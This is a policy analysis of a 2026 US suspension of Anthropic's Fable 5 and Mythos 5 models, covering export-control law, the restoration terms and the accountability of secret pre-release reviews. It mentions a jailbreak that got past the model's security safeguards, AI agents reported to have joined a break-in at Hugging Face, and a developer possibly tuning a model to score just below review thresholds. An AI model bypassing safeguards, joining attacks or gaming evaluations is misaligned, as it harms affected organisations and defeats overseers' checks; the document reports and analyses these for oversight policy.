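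The government has some counterarguments. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless (2026) sets out the argument that export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. A rival can also copy some of a model's skills by training another model on a huge number of its answers, a method called distillation, so wide access might transfer part of the technology. Rozenshtein adds that a model's answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled hacking tool.

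These arguments are probably not enough, according to the Harvard Law Review. The rule on foreigners inside the United States does not cover programs in ready-to-run form, even though a determined expert can reverse-engineer them, so the possibility of distillation seems a weak basis for control. The letter also restricted the models as a whole rather than particular answers. The government's position is strongest for Anthropic's foreign engineers who handle the weights directly, though some of them may have been the people best able to repair the safeguards.

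The procedure was also disputed. Kessler said the letter had not gone through a review by other departments and did not need one. Four members of Congress had already written on 18 June that the provision on emerging technologies requires an interagency process and public notice, and had asked whether the department had complied (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Because the government withdrew the controls a week later, the courts may never have to decide whether using a model is an export.

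### The terms of restoration

The letter of 26 June allowed the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place.

The letter of 30 June ended the licence requirement for both models. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, report these terms:

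- Anthropic will proactively detect and address security risks in the models.
- It will work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.
- It will tell the government about malicious activity.
- The Commerce Department may reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic fails to keep its commitments.

The reported terms include no deadline or measurable standard, so the two sides could easily disagree about whether Anthropic has complied. The law firm Spencer Fane titled its analysis *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, which seems about right.

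Anthropic was more specific in its announcement. For models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it promised designated agencies early access to the model and its safeguards, with company engineers to help them test. It also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, let them test the fixes, and provide computing power for government research. These are public promises, and a reviewer should not assume that breaking one would breach the terms of the letter.

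Lutnick wrote publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to NDTV Profit (2026). The word "approve" is surprising because the executive order signed four weeks earlier had ruled out using its review process as a licensing system. In July, Kessler said more bluntly that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's voluntary process. Developers have to consider that warning when deciding whether to take part.

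### Judging the decision

The public arguments mixed up several claims, and the evidence for them differs greatly.

| Claim | Evidence made public | What would have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| A user can get Fable 5 to do security work that its safeguards should block | Good. Amazon's researchers did it, and Anthropic accepts that they did | A success rate over repeated attempts |
| The bypass gives attackers abilities that other models don't | None from the government. Anthropic's tests point the other way, but only on easy tasks | The same bypass on harder tasks, compared with Mythos 5 and rival models |
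| Foreign military intelligence was using the models, or was about to | A suspicion reported by unnamed sources | Anthropic's account records, checked against intelligence |

Amazon's findings directly supported only the first claim. Justifying the order required at least the second, and the order's legal basis pointed to the third. The NSA may have had good evidence for both, but secret evidence can't persuade people who haven't seen it, including the company that has to make the repair.

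The two sides also used different baselines. Amazon's researchers compared what Fable 5 did with what its safeguards were meant to allow, and found a gap. Anthropic compared Fable 5 with other models already on sale, which is the right baseline for measuring the marginal risk to the public. Anthropic's severity scheme for jailbreaks uses the same baseline, but the company drafted the scheme after this dispute and benefits from that baseline.

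On 12 June Anthropic had neither a written finding from the government nor a published test that a repaired model would have to pass. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order. Rep. Liccardo's office asked twelve questions in its letter, including whether other models had the same ability, whether the developer got a chance to fix the problem, and what criteria would end the restriction. Officials should have been able to answer these three before they sent the order, or within a few days if they believed an attack was imminent.

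Narrower measures were available. If the bypass was the problem, Anthropic could have sent every request to find or fix security flaws to the older Opus 4.8, where Fable 5 already sent blocked requests, until it had a better classifier. This would have annoyed many programmers, but everyone else could have kept using Fable 5. Officials say Anthropic refused when they asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. If so, the company shares the blame for the lack of a compromise. But the government could still have ordered a partial restriction, assuming it had the legal power to order a complete one.

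The bypass is an especially weak explanation for suspending Mythos 5. The model's users were trusted partners who already had a version with fewer safeguards, so they didn't need a bypass to get simple security work out of it. The suspension makes more sense if officials suspected that someone linked to China had access through one of those partners. Semafor reports that officials worried that some partners, including a South Korean telecommunications company, were too closely linked to China. In that case, officials could have suspended that partner and checked the others. They could also have exempted Anthropic's foreign engineers on the first day, as they did two weeks later.

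### What the shutdown cost

Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. Opus 4.8 and the company's other models stayed online, so a typical user lost the difference between Fable 5 and the next best model, which may have been very small for someone writing emails.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses that had built Fable 5 into their products to find every tool that might send requests to either model, including tools that switch to the newest version automatically. It also advised them to check whether foreign employees could use those tools. In Britain, the MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access overnight while doing vital research. There is no reliable figure for these losses.

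Defenders lost their best tool for at least two weeks. Partners that already had the earlier Mythos Preview could presumably keep using it, which would have limited the damage. The repair also had a lasting drawback, because the new classifier flagged more harmless coding requests, as Anthropic admitted. Moussouris had warned that any attempt to block the behaviour would make the model worse at defensive work.

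The shutdown may have prevented attacks, but no public evidence shows that it did. If Anthropic's tests were right, anyone who wanted only the help that Amazon's researchers got could probably have got it from another model.

The order may also make future problems harder to discover. Nolan reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Outside security researchers may also hesitate to tell officials about a modest bypass, because officials might respond by shutting down a model the researchers' own company uses.

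## Checking the reviewers: secrecy, independence, time limits and appeal

The dispute over Fable 5 was hard to settle because outsiders couldn't check the government's evidence. Some secrecy is unavoidable when officials test how well a model breaks into computers. But a company that loses a month of sales, or a hospital that loses a tool overnight, can reasonably ask whether the officials followed rules they had set beforehand, whether they had a stake in the result, and who can correct them if they are wrong. The public record contains very little of this information for the review under Executive Order 14409.

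### What has to stay secret

Secrecy keeps a hacking test's questions out of models' training data and hides the NSA's techniques from foreign agencies. A Semafor column adds that the review may be most useful as an early look at models' offensive skills, which a government would want to keep secret anyway.

These are good reasons to hide the tests, but much weaker reasons to hide how long a review lasts or how officials choose trusted partners. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, made this distinction in August, after the White House decided not to publish its framework. According to Mitchell, he accepted that officials might need to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

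Defenders of the decision also argued that the framework was still changing. That is a poor reason, since agencies often publish drafts, as NIST did in January with its guide to benchmarks.

The secrecy also favours the companies that take part, since they can read the framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that much of the industry doesn't know which models the framework covers, what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners are.

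### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four federal offices for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, and sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) seeks the framework's text, the names of the participants, the terms they agreed to and the criteria for access, but not the classified benchmark or thresholds. It also quotes a White House official who acknowledged that the framework was unclassified, but said this didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

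On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list, which includes a seven-page framework dated 31 July and a seven-page draft of the executive order from May. The other 28 are messages, nearly all emails, that tell AI companies which trusted partners may have early access to a model.

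The government says it is withholding the framework partly because disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The exemption it cites applies only to classified information, which is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August. Officials may have classified the document later, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. The government also says it can't separate out any part for release, which seems unlikely for a document that had to include rules on intellectual property and nondisclosure. A judge could resolve both points by reading the seven pages in private, but Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling by 6 November.

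The review's legal basis is also unclear from the records. Protect Democracy had asked for documents that identify it, and the government pointed only to the draft order. A voluntary programme may not need a specific statute, but the need is much greater if companies can't realistically refuse to take part.

### What CAISI may publish

De Mooy writes that the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models days after President Trump signed the order in June. CAISI and UK AISI still published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July. If the administration did give that instruction, it may have covered only American models, or officials may have made an exception.

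Members of the public who want to compare models can read CAISI's view of Kimi K3 directly, but they have to rely on Anthropic's description of CAISI's view of Fable 5's safeguards. CAISI could publish a short statement saying which version it tested, for how long, and what it found, without revealing any test questions.

### The export-control precedent

De Mooy gives export controls as an example of public thresholds with classified methods. Under these controls, a manufacturer can compare its product with a published figure to find out whether the rules apply.

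The comparison isn't exact, because an engineer can work out a chip's performance from its design, but a developer has to test a model to learn what it can do. A public threshold for AI would therefore have to use a rough substitute, such as computing power, or describe a skill. For example, the government could announce that it wants to review any model that can take over a defended company network without human help. Most developers could tell whether their model was close to that threshold, and the NSA could keep its own practice network secret.

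A developer might train its model to perform slightly below the level in the published description. The secret test would reveal this if it differed enough from the tests the developer could guess.

Public thresholds also don't remove official discretion. The letter that stopped Fable 5 came from the export-control system too. A published threshold would make surprise interventions rarer, but a determined official could still intervene without warning.

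The NSA could easily show later that nobody had moved a secret threshold to suit a particular company. Before each review, it could publish a cryptographic hash of the document that sets the threshold, as Anthropic did for software flaws it couldn't yet disclose. Congressional staff with security clearances could then check the document against the hash.

### Who checks the NSA

The director of the NSA helps set the standard for a covered frontier model and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the role to catch mistakes. For instance, if the benchmark contained a faulty task, the NSA would have to notice its own error.

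The objection is slightly too strong. Pillsbury, a law firm, explains that several agencies develop the benchmark and that the director consults other officials before deciding. But they all belong to the same administration, and the director doesn't have to follow their advice. Some may also have too few people to argue with the NSA. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

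The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term research for the government. They already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government officials would still make the final decision.

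The centres would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already pays them. A centre that regularly embarrassed the NSA might worry about losing its next contract.

Conflicts can also come from a centre's other work. One of the Federation's candidates belongs to MITRE, a nonprofit that runs a Pentagon advisory project whose leaders include Elon Musk. His company xAI develops models that MITRE might have to assess. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that a federal judge described the project this way in November, in a lawsuit that is unresolved. Nothing suggests that MITRE would favour xAI, but a sensible rule would bar MITRE from assessing models from xAI or its direct rivals.

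The Federation accepts that another assessor would take time and money, but considers both manageable. In a 30-day review, a week spent checking the NSA's work would take up nearly a quarter of the time. The centre could instead check the benchmark whenever it changes, and then a random quarter of the reviews. If an error affected every review, the centre would have a 90% chance of examining at least one of the first eight (1 − 0.75⁸). It would miss an error in a single review three times out of four, so a developer that disputed a result should be able to ask for a check.

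### Evaluators who depend on the developer

Private evaluators are independent of the government, but they need developers to give them access to models, and some also depend on developers for money. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may not get access to the developer's next model.

Invited evaluators can still produce embarrassing findings. OpenAI invited two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and reported on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report, that roughly 700 of 1,200 AI agents had joined the attack. Protect Democracy contrasts this speed with the government's silence about its own tests.

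The case is weaker evidence about problems that nobody outside the company has discovered. Hugging Face already knew about the break-in, so OpenAI had little to gain from keeping investigators out. But a company that finds a worrying result in an unreleased model can choose not to invite investigators.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for months, could reduce this problem. They can see failed tests, earlier versions of a model and arguments among the staff, which an outside team with a week of access would probably miss. In September 2026, Dario Amodei used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

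But people who work beside a company's staff every day may also come to share their assumptions. How much an embedded evaluator's opinion is worth depends on the terms, and a reviewer who receives one should ask:

- Who pays the evaluator? A common fund that several developers pay into would be better than a fee from the company under assessment.
- Can the company end the arrangement early, and would it have to explain why in public?
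- Can the evaluator take a concern to CAISI, or publish it, without the company's permission?
- Which models, logs and meetings are off limits?

### Five questions for the review

De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable. She proposes five questions that a developer, a customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer about any such review. The table lists each proposal, what is publicly known, and the proposal's main difficulty.

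| Question | What is publicly known | What De Mooy proposes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | The NSA's director decides, using a secret benchmark | Publish the kinds of ability that count, the standard of proof and the process | Developers may aim just below a published limit |
| How long can a review last, and what happens then? | Up to 30 days of access; no public rule on extensions | A maximum period, then release unless officials invoke a defined legal power | Testers may not have finished with a dangerous model |
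| Who gets early access? | About 100 organisations had it by August; no published criteria | Published criteria | A list of names would show attackers where to find the model |
| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | The order creates no enforceable rights | Written reasons, a path out of the restriction, and appeal to another authority | The reasons may reveal intelligence |
| What will the public learn? | Very little | Yearly figures on reviews, their length and their results; prompt notice of a restriction | A few figures can identify a company when there are only a few developers |

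A developer can formally release its model after 30 days, even if the review is unfinished, because the order gives officials no power to stop it. But OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 when officials asked, before any rule existed on when such a period starts or ends. De Mooy wants release to be the explicit default when the time runs out. Otherwise an agency can delay a model indefinitely by not finishing its review.

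Conversely, a developer could use up the review period by giving testers a faulty connection for two weeks. The period should therefore start when the testers have working access, and pause if they lose it. Unfinished reviews may also be fairly common. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* notes that the government had considered 90 days before settling on 30.

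De Mooy would let a review end in only five ways: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length to get more evidence, or restriction under a named law. This makes the default less dangerous, because officials who run out of time have options between full release and no release. With the invented Larch 4, they could ask for two more weeks to finish the repeat trial while vetted defenders used the model.

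Officials would have to give written reasons for each outcome. In June 2026, Anthropic could have learned from two paragraphs which problem it had to fix. If the full reasons are classified, the company needs at least one employee with the clearance to read them.

**Appeal.** A developer may need a right of appeal even in a voluntary review that it can leave. Taking part may be close to mandatory in practice, according to Mondaq's account, and the head of the export-control bureau has reminded companies of the powers he has if they don't take part. The more a company stands to lose by refusing, the stronger its claim to an appeal.

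An appeal also has to be quick. The lawsuit over the Fable 5 order was only a week old when the government withdrew the order. A small panel with security clearances and its own technical advisers could decide within days, perhaps with help from one of the research centres.

**Trusted partners.** Early access may be worth more to a company than anything else in the review. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The records withheld from Protect Democracy are consistent with this report. The government says the partners' names come from customer lists it received in confidence, so companies apparently propose customers and officials approve them.

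It is reasonable to keep the names secret, because an attacker could use them to choose whose account to steal. That reason doesn't apply to the criteria, and the Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A rule might cover anyone who runs a power grid or maintains widely used software. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source library could then find out whether it was worth applying.

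### Political use and emergencies

If the release criteria are secret, officials could use them to reward friendly companies and punish others. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the administration has already used its regulatory powers this way and doesn't deserve blind trust.

The best evidence for this fear comes from the dispute over Anthropic's military contracts. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, a federal judge wrote that the government's measures "appear designed to punish Anthropic" and called this illegal retaliation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called the ruling "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors. As technology chief, he is also one of the leaders of the president's Super Intelligence Force.

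The evidence is limited because the judge was considering a ban on government use, not a review of a model's abilities, and because an appeals court later upheld a separate measure against the company. Nothing public shows that officials have marked down a model under the new framework because they disliked its developer, but outsiders would have trouble detecting this because the results and criteria are secret.

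The opposing argument is that officials need discretion in an emergency, when they can't wait for a hearing. Nobody can write rules in advance for every kind of danger, so a rigid list of grounds might leave out the one that matters.

Letting officials act at once but making their orders expire soon can meet both concerns. With a seven-day limit, the Fable 5 controls would have ended on 19 June, 11 days earlier than they did, unless officials had renewed them in writing. Officials might still renew an order every week with the same vague paragraph, so each renewal should require new evidence and the approval of someone who didn't sign the original.

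### A second opinion from Britain

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* describes Politico's sources as a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

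The American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the models. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the official: "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The policy makes some sense, because a model that can find flaws in American networks could do so for any government that uses it, including a friendly one.

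Anthropic had already kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, saying the model was available only to a set of US organisations. In its announcement, quoted by enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, the company said it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners as soon as possible. Anthropic declined to comment on Politico's report, so it is unclear whether the request explains the decision.

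The request doesn't seem to have ended Britain's access to models, though Britain may have lost time. The institute's director told a parliamentary committee in September that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. The institute also published results for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December.

Suppose American testers miss one dangerous flaw in five, and British testers also miss one in five, for unrelated reasons. Together they would miss only one in 25. The real benefit of a second review is smaller because the two countries' institutes share some tests and so probably miss some of the same flaws. If the British get the model after its launch, one flaw in five reaches the public before they start testing.

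Fable 5 shows what a second team can add. Anthropic reported that CAISI had praised the model's safeguards, while UK AISI's team was making progress towards a universal jailbreak. An official who had heard only the praise would not have known about that progress.

Testing in sequence also takes longer. If the American review takes 30 days and the British need another two weeks, a developer must delay its launch by two weeks or go ahead without the British results. A company under commercial pressure will often go ahead. It would be better for the two institutes to test at the same time, as they did with Kimi K3, on computers that the developer controls. American officials could still ask the British to withhold details of specific flaws until US agencies had fixed them.

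### What Congress could change

The bills before Congress deal more with developers than with the officials who review them. De Mooy describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as an attempt to fill the accountability gap with transparency rules, independent audits and security tests. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after it receives a report of a serious incident. Both bills would help keep Congress informed, but a developer in Anthropic's position would also need a way to appeal and a time limit for reviewers. De Mooy mentions neither in describing the bills.

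The FRONTIER Act's limits on state reporting duties could leave the public with less information, because those duties now produce some of the few public documents about these models. Unless federal law imposed an equivalent duty, secret review would make up more of the remaining oversight.

Congress has more immediate influence over GOLD EAGLE, the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched in July. Companies that share information with it rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to protect them from lawsuits. A senior official said the clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged" without that protection, which was due to expire on 30 September 2026. In August the Senate voted to extend it, but only until 11 December, and the House's version of the same spending bill had no extension. The government also cites the 2015 law as a reason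 to withhold the review framework. Members of Congress could refuse to vote for a longer extension until they have read the framework.
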